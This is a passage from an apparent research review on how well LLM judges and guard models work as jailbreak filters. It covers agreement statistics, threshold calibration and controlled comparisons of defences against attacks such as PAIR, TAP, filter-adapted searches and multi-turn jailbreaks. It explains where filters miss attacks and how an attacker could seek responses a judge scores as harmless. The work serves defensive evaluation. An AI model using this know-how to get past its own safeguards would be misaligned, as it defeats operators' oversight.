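Only four benchmarks, with 414 responses between them, concern jailbreaks. All the responses come from Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft.

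| Benchmark | Responses | Harmful | Source of the labels | Jev's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 150 | 51 | HarmBench's classifier | 0.965 |
| JailbreakBench, prompts refined by an attacker model | 64 | 15 | Llama Guard 3 | 0.963 |
| JailbreakBench, role-play prompts | 100 | 1 | Llama Guard 3 | Excluded |
| StrongREJECT | 100 | 39 | StrongREJECT's rubric | 0.993 |

These AUROCs are higher than the headline figure, but they measure agreement with other automated judges, and the task may have been fairly easy. The researchers compared Jev with two crude baselines, response length and a simple classifier trained on each benchmark's own labels to recognise patterns of words and characters. On the median jailbreak benchmark, Jev beat the better baseline by only 0.057. That lead still counts in Jev's favour, because Jev had no such training. But since crude features did nearly as well,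 many of the harmful responses probably look quite unlike the harmless ones.

The better evidence comes from the human labels that Souly and colleagues had published. *Just Ask Jev* used 1,360 of them and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same proportion of "harmful" labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For example, two raters who each call a quarter of the responses harmful would agree on 62.5% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 93%, kappa is (0.93 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about 0.81.

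Jev's kappa with the human labels was 0.809, compared with 0.811 for StrongREJECT's rubric run on GPT-4o mini. Jev ranked the responses better, with an AUROC of 0.971 against 0.929. The two judges disagreed on 116 responses, and people sided with Jev on 49% of those, so the judges agree with people about equally often but make some different mistakes.

On a second set of human labels, from HarmBench, Jev's average kappa with a single annotator was 0.748, and the annotators' kappa with one another was 0.736, so Jev agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. Labels this noisy can't show whether a judge is better than a typical annotator.

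Jev matched the rubric at a much lower price. It cost $0.30 to run on all 19 benchmarks that normally use a paid language model as the judge, compared with $18.96 for the usual judges. Jev would still cost a twelfth as much if the usual judges were all as cheap as GPT-4o mini and Jev answered only one question per response.

Jev did not match the rubric on every chatbot. On responses from GPT-3.5, Jev's kappa was 0.668 and the rubric's was 0.790, although their AUROCs were equal. Even the best threshold, chosen with hindsight, raised Jev's kappa only to 0.688. Two judges with the same AUROC can therefore differ greatly as filters.

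### Why thresholds did not transfer

Suppose on one benchmark Jev scores every harmful response between 0.3 and 0.4 and every harmless one below 0.2. The AUROC is 1, but a threshold of 0.5 catches none of the harmful ones. On another benchmark, harmless responses score between 0.3 and 0.4 and harmful ones above 0.6. The AUROC is again 1, but a threshold of 0.25, which worked perfectly on the first benchmark, blocks every harmless response.

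*Just Ask Jev* found an average gap of only 0.047 between Jev's probabilities and the observed frequencies when all the benchmarks were pooled, because benchmarks where Jev's scores were too high offset those where they were too low. The median gap within individual benchmarks was 0.168. Perfectly calibrated scores would have shown a gap of 0.074 on samples of this size by chance alone.

The main cause was a mismatch in base rates. Jev's average probability of failure typically differed from the true share of failures by 0.125, even where its ranking was excellent. In the worst case, a test of whether a chatbot could be tricked into granting access, Jev's AUROC was 0.953, but its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was 0.095 because it flagged far too few failures. Fitting the threshold to labelled examples raised F1 to 0.928. A standard statistical correction that needs no labels lowered the median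 F1.

The paper recommends fitting the threshold on ten labelled items from the new setting. This raised the median F1 across the benchmarks from 0.706 to 0.793. However, most of the gain came from benchmarks whose labels nobody had checked against people or known answers. Where the labels had been checked, fitting on ten items lowered F1 by 0.025, perhaps because with so few examples, chance can move the threshold in the wrong direction. On the three usable jailbreak benchmarks, fitting thresholds on about half the items produced gains of 0.03 to 0.10.

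Ten labels are a quick way to discover that a judge's scores run much too low, but a poor way to set up a filter for live traffic. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, ten random messages will almost certainly include no harmful ones, so the operator has to add some deliberately. The sample then has a larger share of harmful messages than the traffic does, and the threshold that maximises F1 depends on that share. Ten items are also far too few to measure a low false positive rate.

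Jev's probabilities can also separate clear cases from uncertain ones, a use that depends less on an exact threshold. When the researchers kept only the half of its decisions with probabilities furthest from 0.5, median accuracy rose from 0.793 to 0.933. An operator could let Jev decide the clear cases and send the rest to a slower model or a person, though half is a lot to send on.

### From agreement to filtering

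Agreement with people on saved responses is a useful first test, because a judge that can't recognise a harmful answer when shown the clean request is unlikely to do better without the request. JailbreakBench's 18 misses are a good reason to try JADES first. It is also reasonable to test Jev as a filter, since it matches a respected judge in the human comparisons at a small fraction of the price.

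These agreement figures would not hold for a filter. JADES's results on JailMeter-Eva correspond to a kappa of 0.86, but the same error rates would give a kappa of 0.04 on traffic in which one response in 1,000 was harmful. The error rates would probably change too, because the harmless responses in these collections are mostly refusals and failed jailbreaks, while those in live traffic are ordinary answers such as recipes, homework and code. False alarms on ordinary answers could be much rarer or, as with HarmBench's classifier on SQuAD, much more common.

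Saved responses also differ from those a filter would face, because the attackers who produced them had the opposite aim. In jailbreak research, an attack succeeds when the judge labels the response harmful, so attacks that use a judge's feedback or sample thousands of responses tend to find its false alarms. Someone trying to get past a filter wants the label "harmless", and the same methods would then find harmful responses that the judge misses. Human labels on responses from jailbreak research are therefore little help in estimating how many misses such an attacker could find.

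## Small tests of judges as filters

Since 2023, several groups have used a judge to screen a chatbot's inputs or outputs and counted the jailbreaks that still worked. Many report attack success rates close to zero. These figures all come from fixed attacks, and most of the tests included few or no harmless messages.

### A model that checks its own output

The simplest design uses an ordinary language model as the judge. In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) gave each finished response to a second copy of a language model, asked whether the text was harmful, and blocked the response if the answer was yes. They didn't show the checker the user's prompt, so the check doesn't depend on the prompt being free of jailbreak text.

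The researchers collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses from each of two chatbots, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Each model then checked both its own responses and the other's. They put the question either before or after the response.

| Checker | Responses from | Harmful caught, question first | Harmful caught, question last | Harmless flagged, question first | Harmless flagged, question last |
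|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 96% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 96% | 98% | 42% | 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 38% |

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 performed equally well on harmful responses, but only GPT-3.5 made a usable filter, because Llama 2 flagged too many harmless ones. When the prompt asked about harm before showing the response, Llama 2 flagged even answers to requests such as how to open a spreadsheet. Moving the question to the end removed many of these errors without reducing the number of harmful responses caught.

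Phute and colleagues conclude that the method reduces the attack success rate to virtually zero. They inferred this from the share of harmful responses it caught, but they had selected clearly harmful responses by hand, which removed the borderline cases that a checker would find hardest. They tried to include strings from an automated search but could not get the search to work. The samples are also small, so zero false alarms in 50 harmless responses is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%.

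### Repeating instead of classifying

Zhang, Zhang and Foerster (2024), in *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?*, objected that this method asks a model to do something outside its safety training, a mismatch they called "domain shift". Safety training teaches a model to refuse to write harmful text, but a checker has to answer "yes" or "no" about such text. In one example, Claude 2.1 read a series of explicit threats and replied that it did not have enough context to judge them.

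Their alternative, PARDEN, asks the model to repeat the response. Claude refused to repeat the same threats. To detect a refusal automatically, PARDEN compares the copy with the original using BLEU, a measure from machine translation that scores the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1. It blocks a response $y$ if

$$\mathrm{BLEU}(y, \mathrm{REPEAT}(y)) < t$$

where $t$ is a threshold. With Llama 2, harmless responses had an average BLEU of 0.946 and harmful ones 0.435. Copying a long response takes time, but the first 60 tokens were enough. They even worked slightly better than the full text, because copying errors build up.

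The researchers tested PARDEN on 552 harmless responses and 484 harmful ones from Llama 2. They gave the yes-or-no method an adjustable threshold, based on how much more likely the model was to answer "yes" than "no". With both methods set to catch 90% of harmful responses, the yes-or-no method wrongly blocked 24.8% of harmless ones and PARDEN blocked 2.0%. The AUROC was 0.92 for the yes-or-no method and 0.96 for PARDEN. Comparing false positives at an equal catch rate is the right way to test a filter, and few of the other small tests did it.

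The results only partly support the domain-shift explanation. PARDEN's prompt included four short examples of text to repeat, and without them its AUROC for full-length copies fell from 0.955 to 0.941. The yes-or-no question scored lower still, at 0.922, so repetition itself seems to help, but the examples account for some of the gain. The benefit also varied with the material. On a second set of harmful texts, mostly insults and threats, the yes-or-no question wrongly blocked only 1.8% of harmless responses, compared with 0.4% for PARDEN.

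PARDEN depends on the safety training of the model that repeats the text. Zhang and colleagues also tried Mistral 7B, which complied with harmful requests whenever asked. To catch 90% of harmful responses with Mistral, they had to block every harmless response in four tests out of five. PARDEN also misses text that is harmful only because of its purpose, such as a fake customer review. Zhang and colleagues did not test an attack aimed at the repetition step.

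Two months later, *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* used the plain question again and got better results. The researchers added a string found by automated search to 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection. Without a filter, the attack succeeded against Vicuna 95% of the time. The rate fell to 0% when another language model first classified the prompts as safe or unsafe. The models used as evaluators also let nearly all harmless requests through. This is evidence against the idea that the yes-or-no format is a serious handicap, although the two papers tested different texts.

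That experiment graded responses by matching refusal phrases. This method is known to count too many successes, so it can't have made the figure misleadingly low. A more serious limitation is that this kind of attack leaves the harmful request in plain words next to the added string, which makes it much easier for an input filter to detect than a request the attacker has reworded. Even so, three commercial moderation services that detected most of the plain requests missed many of them once the string was added.

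### GuardShield

GuardShield, from October 2024, was the first of these filters to use a purpose-built jailbreak judge. Liu and colleagues tested it as a filter for the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, using 330 harmful requests disguised by four automated attacks. The judge reads only the disguised prompt and the response, both of which would be available in live use. The table compares attack success rates under GuardShield with those under two guard models.

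| Defence | AutoDAN | PAIR | AdvPrompter | AmpleGCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 40.6% | 37.3% | 14.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 9.1% | 8.5% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GuardShield | 0% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

GuardShield let through two successful jailbreaks in total. Llama Guard 3, an ordinary guard model, let through none, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a judge.

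The near-zero figures are surprising because the same judge made many more mistakes in the paper's other tests. It missed 13% of successful jailbreaks on a human-labelled test set and 51% on a second set in ten languages. Llama Guard 3 missed 19% and 37%. The jailbreaks in the filter test may have been easier to recognise, or GuardShield may have used a lower threshold.

The grading may also have helped GuardShield. GPT-4 decided which attacks had succeeded, using nearly the same instructions as the GPT-4 system that produced GuardShield's training labels. GuardShield had therefore learned to imitate its own grader. But Llama Guard 3 had no such training and did at least as well, so the grading can't be the whole explanation.

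Liu and colleagues included no harmless prompts in the filter test, which may have worked against them. The error rates on their main human-labelled set imply that GuardShield's judge flagged about 6% of the harmless responses and Llama Guard 3 about 16%. If the same pattern holds in ordinary traffic, GuardShield is the better filter of the two, but a test with only harmful requests can't detect that advantage.

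### The Jev output filter

*Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) is mostly about a new attack, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a jailbreak while Jev scores the chatbot's responses. It ends with a short experiment that tests the same Jev score as an output filter.

The score combines two of Jev's judgements about a response $y$ to a clean request $x$. The first is $P_{\text{engage}}$, the probability that the response at least partly attempts what the request asks. The second is $S$, a rating from 0 to 1 of how specific and actionable the content is. The filter blocks the response if

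$$m(x,y) = P_{\text{engage}} \times S \ge 0.5$$

A response with an engagement probability of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6 scores 0.54, so the filter blocks it. If the specificity were 0.5, the score would be 0.45 and the response would pass. The formula is similar to StrongREJECT's.

Tan and colleagues tested the filter on one chatbot, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, with 100 AdvBench requests. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 and with a filter that blocks improbable text. The improbable-text filter didn't change any attack's success rate. They used HarmBench's classifier to determine which attacks had succeeded. Because there were 100 requests, each percentage below is also a count of responses.

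| Attack | No filter | Jev on outputs | Llama Guard on outputs | Llama Guard on inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's own attack | 86% | 1% | 28% | 47% |
| TAP | 76% | 4% | 23% | 33% |
| PAIR | 57% | 3% | 24% | 32% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 45% | 1% | 10% | 10% |

At first sight, Jev is a far better output filter than an established guard model. Several features of the experiment make this conclusion premature.

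#### The filter knew the clean request

According to the paper's appendix, Jev receives both the original harmful request and the response. A live filter doesn't have the original request, and *SoK* showed how much a judge's verdicts can change without it.

In this set-up, Jev's questions cover whether the response attempts the request and how specific it is, but not whether anything is harmful. This was enough in the experiment because every request was harmful. In live use, an operator might supply the user's own prompt instead. The score would then measure how fully the chatbot had answered the user, and the most helpful answers would score highest. A complete recipe for a sponge cake would probably score close to 1, so the filter would block it.

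TypeSafe, Jev's developer, recommends a different design. Its published recipe, which *Same Attack, Different Judge* reproduces, asks Jev four yes-or-no questions about particular kinds of harm in each input, such as whether the text is a jailbreak attempt, and asks Jev to rate severity. A probability of 0.35 triggers a review, and 0.70 triggers an action such as blocking. These questions do not require a clean request, so the figures from Tan and colleagues do not show how well the recommended set-up works.

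#### One attack sought the score that the filter blocks

The paper's own attack searches for prompts whose responses have a high $m$. The search stops and returns the prompt as soon as a response reaches 0.7. The filter then uses the same score and blocks any response at 0.5 or above.

Every success that ended the search early had thus already scored at least 0.7, well above the filter's threshold of 0.5. Jev's scores vary slightly between runs, but too little for many of these responses to fall below 0.5 when scored again. When no response reached 0.7, the search returned the prompt with the highest score it had found. The drop from 86% to 1% is therefore close to a consequence of the design, because the search selected for high scores from the same judge that was then used as the filter.

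An attacker facing this filter would instead want a harmful response that gets a low score. The experiment gives no evidence about how hard such responses are to find, because none of its attacks searched for them.

#### Two judges agreed

The other three attacks did not use Jev. PAIR and TAP took their feedback from GPT-4o mini, and AutoDAN-Turbo took it from a judge based on Google's Gemma. The results for these three attacks are more informative, but they mainly measure how often Jev agrees with HarmBench's classifier.

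HarmBench's classifier labelled 57 responses to PAIR attacks harmful, and Jev blocked 54 of them. Jev also blocked 72 of 76 for TAP and 44 of 45 for AutoDAN-Turbo, for a total of 170 out of 178, or 96%. *Just Ask Jev* had already found that Jev and HarmBench's classifier agreed closely. The table leaves out any harmful responses that the classifier missed, and nobody checked whether the 178 were harmful. Tan and colleagues also scored their attacks with StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge, but their filter results use only HarmBench's verdicts.

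This way of grading may also put Llama Guard at a disadvantage, because it is a guard model and the grader is a judge. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) compared the two kinds of verdict on the same stored responses to a code-based attack. The attack success rates from the guard model WildGuard and a judge based on GPT-5 mini differed by up to 40 percentage points, and neither was consistently higher. Llama Guard may therefore have let some responses through because its definition of harm differs from the grader's. If Llama Guard had also been the grader, its score would have been perfect, which is why *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024) used human graders.

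Llama Guard's results differed so much between two experiments that either one would be a poor guide to the other. In the GuardShield experiment, Llama Guard 3 cut PAIR's success rate from 40.6% to 0%. Here the same version, filtering the outputs of the same type of attack, cut it only from 57% to 24%. The chatbot, the requests and the grader all differed, so the two experiments can't show which difference mattered.

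#### No harmless messages

The paper's defence section and appendix give no false positive rate. The experiment included no harmless requests, so a filter that blocked every response would have done better than Jev in every row.

Without harmless responses, the test also can't show whether 0.5 is a good threshold, because lowering it could only have improved the published figures. The comparison with Llama Guard has the same problem, since one model may catch more jailbreaks simply by blocking more of everything.

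This is a practical concern because HarmBench's classifier, which graded the experiment, fails on ordinary text. When Kim and colleagues used it as an output filter, it labelled a statement that Huguenot emigrants first went to Switzerland and the Netherlands as harmful. Jev might do much better on ordinary text, but its agreement with HarmBench on harmful requests is not evidence that it would.

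### How much a test of 100 requests can show

Even a perfectly designed experiment of this size would leave wide uncertainty. If a filter lets through $k$ successful jailbreaks out of $n$, the true rate $p$ could be somewhat higher or lower than $k/n$. The standard exact method treats the number of successes as binomial and keeps every value of $p$ that makes the observed result reasonably likely. For one success in 100, the upper end of the 95% interval is the $p$ that solves

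$$(1-p)^{100} + 100\,p\,(1-p)^{99} = 0.025$$

The left side is the probability of at most one success. The solution is about 5.4%, and the corresponding lower end is 0.03%.

| Successes in 100 | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% to 5% |
| 3 | 1% to 9% |
| 4 | 1% to 10% |
| 24 | 16% to 34% |

The differences between 1%, 3% and 4% in the Jev column therefore mean very little. With PAIR, however, the intervals for 3 and 24 successes are far apart, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap between Jev and Llama Guard, though other explanations remain possible.

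The uncertainty matters because attackers can try again. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 18% if the true success rate is 1%, and 67% if it is 5.4%. Both rates are compatible with the experiment.

Showing that a rate is very low takes many more requests. If a test produces no successes at all, researchers can rule out a true rate of $p$ or more with 95% confidence when

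$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{or roughly} \quad n \ge \frac{3}{p}$$

Ruling out a rate of 1% therefore takes about 300 requests, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. Running four attacks on the same 100 requests does not give 400 independent samples, because a request that is hard for the filter under one attack may also be hard under the others. The same caution applies to GuardShield's two successes among 1,320 responses, which came from only 330 requests.

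These intervals also account only for sampling error among similar requests. They do not account for a different chatbot, a different grader or a new attack, and the contrast between Llama Guard's two results suggests that such changes can matter far more.

### What the Jev result supports

Tan and colleagues describe their filter as simple and exploratory, and say it has potential. As an exploratory result, theirs is useful. Given a harmful request and a response, Jev flagged nearly everything that a respected classifier labelled a successful jailbreak, including the output of three attacks that did not involve Jev. The researchers apparently did not tune the threshold for flagging a response.

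An operator could use this ability when the clean request is available. For example, a company testing its own chatbot before release has the clean requests because its testers wrote them. Jev could also check saved conversations after a person has worked out what a suspicious user wanted. Both uses are closer to judging than to live filtering.

The result also justifies a better experiment. It would give Jev only the information a live filter would have, mix the jailbreaks with many ordinary requests, and have people grade the responses. It would also compare Jev and Llama Guard at equal false positive rates, as Zhang and colleagues did with PARDEN.

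### A test with harmless requests

In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (November 2026), Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested harmless requests as well as harmful ones, but the harmful ones contained no jailbreaks. The chatbot was a very small Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used all 520 AdvBench requests and XSTest, which has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous.

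They tried two arrangements. In the simpler one, Jev rated each prompt's probability of harm and blocked the prompt if the rating was 0.5 or more. In the other, Jev blocked prompts only at 0.9 or more and allowed those below 0.3. For prompts in between, the chatbot wrote a response, and Jev blocked the response if it scored 0.5 or more.

| Arrangement | AdvBench requests answered | Harmful XSTest prompts answered | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
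|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 67.1% | 89.0% | 1.2% |
| Jev on prompts | 0.4% | 7.5% | 10.8% |
| Jev on prompts, and on responses in unclear cases | 0.6% | 18.5% | 4.0% |

With the simple filter, the AdvBench results look as good as any in Tan and colleagues' experiment. But on XSTest, Jev blocked 24 of the 250 harmless prompts, and the chatbot itself refused another three. The system also answered a much larger share of XSTest's harmful prompts than of AdvBench's. Jev gave AdvBench prompts an average probability of harm of 0.98, compared with 0.87 for XSTest's harmful prompts. AdvBench requests are so obviously harmful that almost any threshold works on them, and Cognetti and Krishnamachari warn that testing on AdvBench alone may overstate a filter's robustness.

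The 10.8% is probably higher than the rate on everyday traffic, because XSTest's harmless prompts are deliberately written to resemble harmful ones. They include questions about choking an opponent in judo and about what suicide is. But people do ask such questions, and some who ask may need the answer.

The check on responses is the closest of these tests to a live output filter, because Jev saw each response without the request. It blocked 7 of 36 responses to harmful prompts (19%) and 6 of 43 responses to harmless ones (14%), so it barely distinguished between the two. One of the researchers read the 13 blocked responses and found seven harmful and six safe.

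This is far below the 96% that Jev caught when it had the clean request, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The 79 responses were the hard cases, where Jev had already been unsure about the prompt. Some of the responses to harmful prompts were also probably harmless, because a very small chatbot often gives poor answers. In a sample of 40 unfiltered responses to harmful prompts, six were safe. The result still gives good reason to doubt that Jev would perform as well as it did in the earlier experiment if it didn't have the clean request.

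The extra checks in the more complicated arrangement were not clearly worthwhile either. Raising the simple filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.765 also brought refusals of harmless prompts down to 4.0%, and the chatbot then answered 4.6% of all harmful prompts, compared with 5.6% with the response check. Tuning every threshold in the complicated arrangement reduced that 5.6% to 3.9%, but the researchers chose and tested those thresholds on the same data.

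They also chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest. A system tuned to refuse at most 10% of harmless prompts refused 14% of the new ones. The test set had only about 100 harmless prompts, so chance could explain the difference, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 22%.

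## Controlled comparisons of defences

The small tests each used their own chatbot, requests and grader, so their results are a poor basis for ranking filters. A few larger studies have tested many defences under the same protocol, and they often found that a filter stopped nearly all attacks of one kind but very few of another.

### A test with one kind of harm

*Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, from December 2024, examined whether defences would work if they had to prevent only one kind of harm, in this case bomb-making. A successful defence had to stop a chatbot from giving competent help with bomb-making while preserving the chatbot's other abilities.

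The researchers graded the responses by hand to avoid circular grading. They counted a response as harmful only if it contained accurate, specific information that went well beyond an encyclopaedia's basic description and was not already in the user's prompt, and if the whole exchange was complete enough for a schoolchild to act on. This is much stricter than the standards of HarmBench or StrongREJECT. The researchers could not read every response, so they first used a program to select those with a suspicious number of relevant words, which means some of the reported success rates are minimums.

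They tested seven safety-trained chatbots, three versions of GPT-3.5 with extra training on known attacks, and five existing classifiers. Each of these failed against at least one attack. The researchers then built a transcript classifier, which reads both the user's request and the chatbot's response. It works in three steps:

1. A program converts the transcript to capital letters and puts randomly generated tags around it, so that the classifier can tell the transcript from its own instructions.
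2. GPT-4o works through a checklist, which covers signs of manipulation, requests for dangerous information and dangerous content in the response.
3. A strict program reads GPT-4o's answers. It blocks the response if any answer is "yes", or if the answers are not in the expected format.

The format check matters because a jailbreak that disrupts the classifier's output then gets blocked.

To compare classifiers with different thresholds, the researchers asked how many ordinary requests each would have to refuse in order to catch every successful jailbreak. If $s$ is the classifier's score, $J$ the set of successful jailbreaks and $B$ a set of ordinary requests, then

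$$\tau = \min_{j \in J} s(j), \qquad \text{refusal rate} = \frac{|\{b \in B : s(b) \ge \tau\}|}{|B|}$$

The ordinary requests came from AlpacaEval, a collection of 805 everyday instructions. The researchers considered a classifier broken if its refusal rate exceeded 5%. This rate depends entirely on the successful jailbreak that the classifier scores lowest, so a single score of zero produces a refusal rate of 100%.

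| Classifier | Fixed jailbreaks | Automated rewriting | Hand-written prompts | Prompt injection | Searched strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, short instructions | 0% | 5.8% | 21.7% | 37.9% | 38.3% |
| Llama Guard 2, full instructions | 0% | 6.5% | 18.3% | 36.5% | 23.5% |
| HarmBench, Mistral 7B | 0% | 0.4% | 96.4% | 30.7% | 100% |
| HarmBench, Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0.3% | 6.1% | 65.1% | 30.6% |
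| HarmBench, GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 100% | Not tested |
| Transcript classifier | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

All five existing classifiers had perfect results on the fixed jailbreaks, but each failed against at least one other attack. The GPT-4o version of HarmBench's classifier performed well until the researchers tried prompt injection, which here means text written to mislead the classifier itself.

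The transcript classifier, by contrast, held up against the four attacks that broke the others, but one of the 321 fixed jailbreaks consistently got past it. Because it has no adjustable threshold, this single failure gave it a refusal rate of 100%. One failure matters this much because an attacker who finds a jailbreak that works can keep using it, even if the classifier stops the other 320.

Its good results also came partly from the researchers repeatedly revising its instructions in response to attacks, including six that succeeded among more than 3,000 attempts in a public challenge. They also used it to find the other classifiers' failures during automated rewriting, so that test could not find harmful responses that both it and the classifier being tested missed.

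### Seven safeguards around one chatbot

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, applied seven safeguards to the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, first separately and then together. One was an 8-billion-parameter guard model that checked prompts and responses. Two filters screened for improbable or unusual text, and two probes checked the chatbot's internal activity for signs of harm. The other two were a standing instruction to refuse harmful requests and a voting system that sent the chatbot several slightly altered copies of a prompt and followed the majority of its responses.

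The first attacker was an automated search that combined ready-made sentences into a disguise for each of 100 harmful requests, adapting to each safeguard. Three independent runs gave 300 attempts per safeguard. The second was a language model that read the chatbot's replies and rewrote its own prompts, trying about a thirtieth as many prompts as the first. StrongREJECT's rubric determined which attempts had succeeded.

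| Safeguard | Success rate, sentence search | Success rate, attacker model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Voting over altered prompts | 65% | 19% |
| Improbable-text filter | 72% | 24% |
| Unusual-text filter | 74% | 24% |
| Probe, middle layer | 73% | 21% |
| Probe, early layer | 75% | 21% |
| Instruction to refuse | 75% | 7% |

The guard model cut the sentence search's success rate from 74% to 3%. Voting had a small but statistically clear effect. The other five safeguards made no clear difference, because their results all fell within the 95% interval for the undefended chatbot (69% to 79%). Based on these results alone, an operator would keep the guard model and discard nearly all the other safeguards.

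The defences ranked differently against the attacker model than against the sentence search. The guard model let through about six times as many attacks as before, even though the attacker model tried far fewer prompts. The attack success rate with the guard model was 19%, close to the 22% for the chatbot with no safeguard. The instruction to refuse, which had not helped against the sentence search, now had the lowest attack success rate.

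The guard model's real benefit against this attacker may be somewhat larger than 3 percentage points, because searches against a safeguard continued from prompts found in the undefended runs and so had more time to find a successful attack. Even so, the guard model's success against one attacker did not reliably predict its performance against the other.

These figures also depended on careful grading. The grader was a safety-trained model, and it declined to score 240 of the 8,003 responses, most of them from the sentence search. A second grader from another developer scored all 240 and labelled 167 harmful. Counting all 240 as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rates by 7 to 9 percentage points wherever the first grader had declined to score responses to the sentence search. This did not happen with any of the guard model's responses.

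One of the researchers then labelled 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. Most were cases where the grader had declined or its repeated judgements had differed. The researcher judged 494 harmful, compared with 402 in the automated labels. Substituting the human labels raised the success rates by at most 6 points, so grading errors can't explain the gap between 3% and 74%.

### Why results depend on the attack

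Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, found the same dependence with attacks that were not adapted to the filters. They tried 19 attacks on undefended chatbots, chose five to represent different types, and tested 15 defences, alone and in combination. They counted a request as broken if any of an attack's permitted attempts succeeded, and one type of attack was allowed up to 80 attempts. HarmBench's classifier graded the responses. When Luo and Han checked it against human labels, it agreed on 82% of responses from undefended chatbots and 90% from defended ones.

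The table gives the share of 100 requests for which jailbreaks succeeded on Vicuna under four filter arrangements. Prompt Guard 2 is a very small classifier from Meta that screens prompts.

| Attack | No filter | Prompt Guard 2 on inputs | WildGuard on inputs | Llama Guard 3 on outputs | Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template with a searched string | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 4% |
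| Searched string alone | 93% | 60% | 3% | 13% | 7% |
| Rules about the style of the answer | 94% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Request hidden among other tasks | 100% | 57% | 23% | 97% | 56% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 91% | 94% | 60% | 39% | 11% |

Llama Guard 3 cut the success rates of two attacks to 6% or less, but the attack that hides a request among other tasks still succeeded on 97 of 100 requests. Prompt Guard stopped two attacks completely but had no effect on the attack that uses a language model to rewrite requests. The average reduction across all five attacks would hide both failures and would depend on which five the researchers chose.

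This is partly because filters detect different signs. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the improbable-text filter blocked every prompt containing a particular string found by search, but none of the prompts made of ordinary sentences. The middle-layer probe blocked 89% of plain harmful requests, but none of the prompts that the sentence search had adapted to the probe.

Filters based on meaning work better when the harmful request stays in plain words, as in the sentence search, than when an attacker model rewrites it. Encoding the request can also hide its meaning. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that tested 18 guard models, found that encoded prompts were harder for them to detect.

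The number of attempts also matters. When WildGuard checked Vicuna's outputs, the attack that hides a request among other tasks succeeded on 15.5% of requests in an average run, but on 65% in at least one run.

Results for the same named attack and filter vary between studies. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) found that PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, and still on more than half when either Llama Guard 3 or OpenAI's moderation service filtered the messages. Llama Guard 3 had done much better against PAIR in the GuardShield experiment and in Tan and colleagues' test. Yeo and colleagues used a stronger attacker model than PAIR's original one, and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4.1 gave any of several parallel attempts the highest score. Their proposed defence, which trains the chatbot to state the purpose of a request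 before answering, reduced PAIR's success rate to 19%.

Filters can block many attack prompts without preventing much harm. *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested three filters on 2,215 attack prompts or conversations aimed at Llama 3 8B. The filters ran under homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on messages without reading them. Their decisions matched those of the unencrypted versions 99.7% of the time, so the results are also evidence about ordinary filters.

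One of the three, JBShield, detects signs of jailbreaks in the chatbot's internal activity. It blocked 48 of 100 prompts from one attack, but the success rate stayed at 11% because all the blocked prompts would have failed anyway. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar result with Llama 2, where the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts but hardly changed which attacks succeeded. The share of prompts a filter blocks therefore doesn't measure protection, and researchers also need to grade the responses.

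### Attacks spread over a conversation

The largest gap in Min and colleagues' results concerns multi-turn attacks, in which an attacker pursues a harmful goal over several messages. Their test included 600 such conversations.

| Filter | Conversations allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 16.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.5% | 16.2% |
| JBShield | 99.2% | 16.3% |
| GradSafe | 99.8% | 16.2% |

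GradSafe examines how training the chatbot to comply with a prompt would change its parameters. No filter stopped more than about one of the 98 successful attacks. On single prompts, by contrast, Llama Guard had cut the success rate of one searched-string attack from 13% to 2%.

La Malfa and colleagues described this problem, in which no single message reveals the harm. Giving a guard model the whole history helps only if the model can follow how the conversation develops, and *SpecGuard* (2026) points out that ordinary guard models' verdicts do not refer to the order of events. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), which examines GradSafe-style detectors, also concludes that detectors need to reason over the history.

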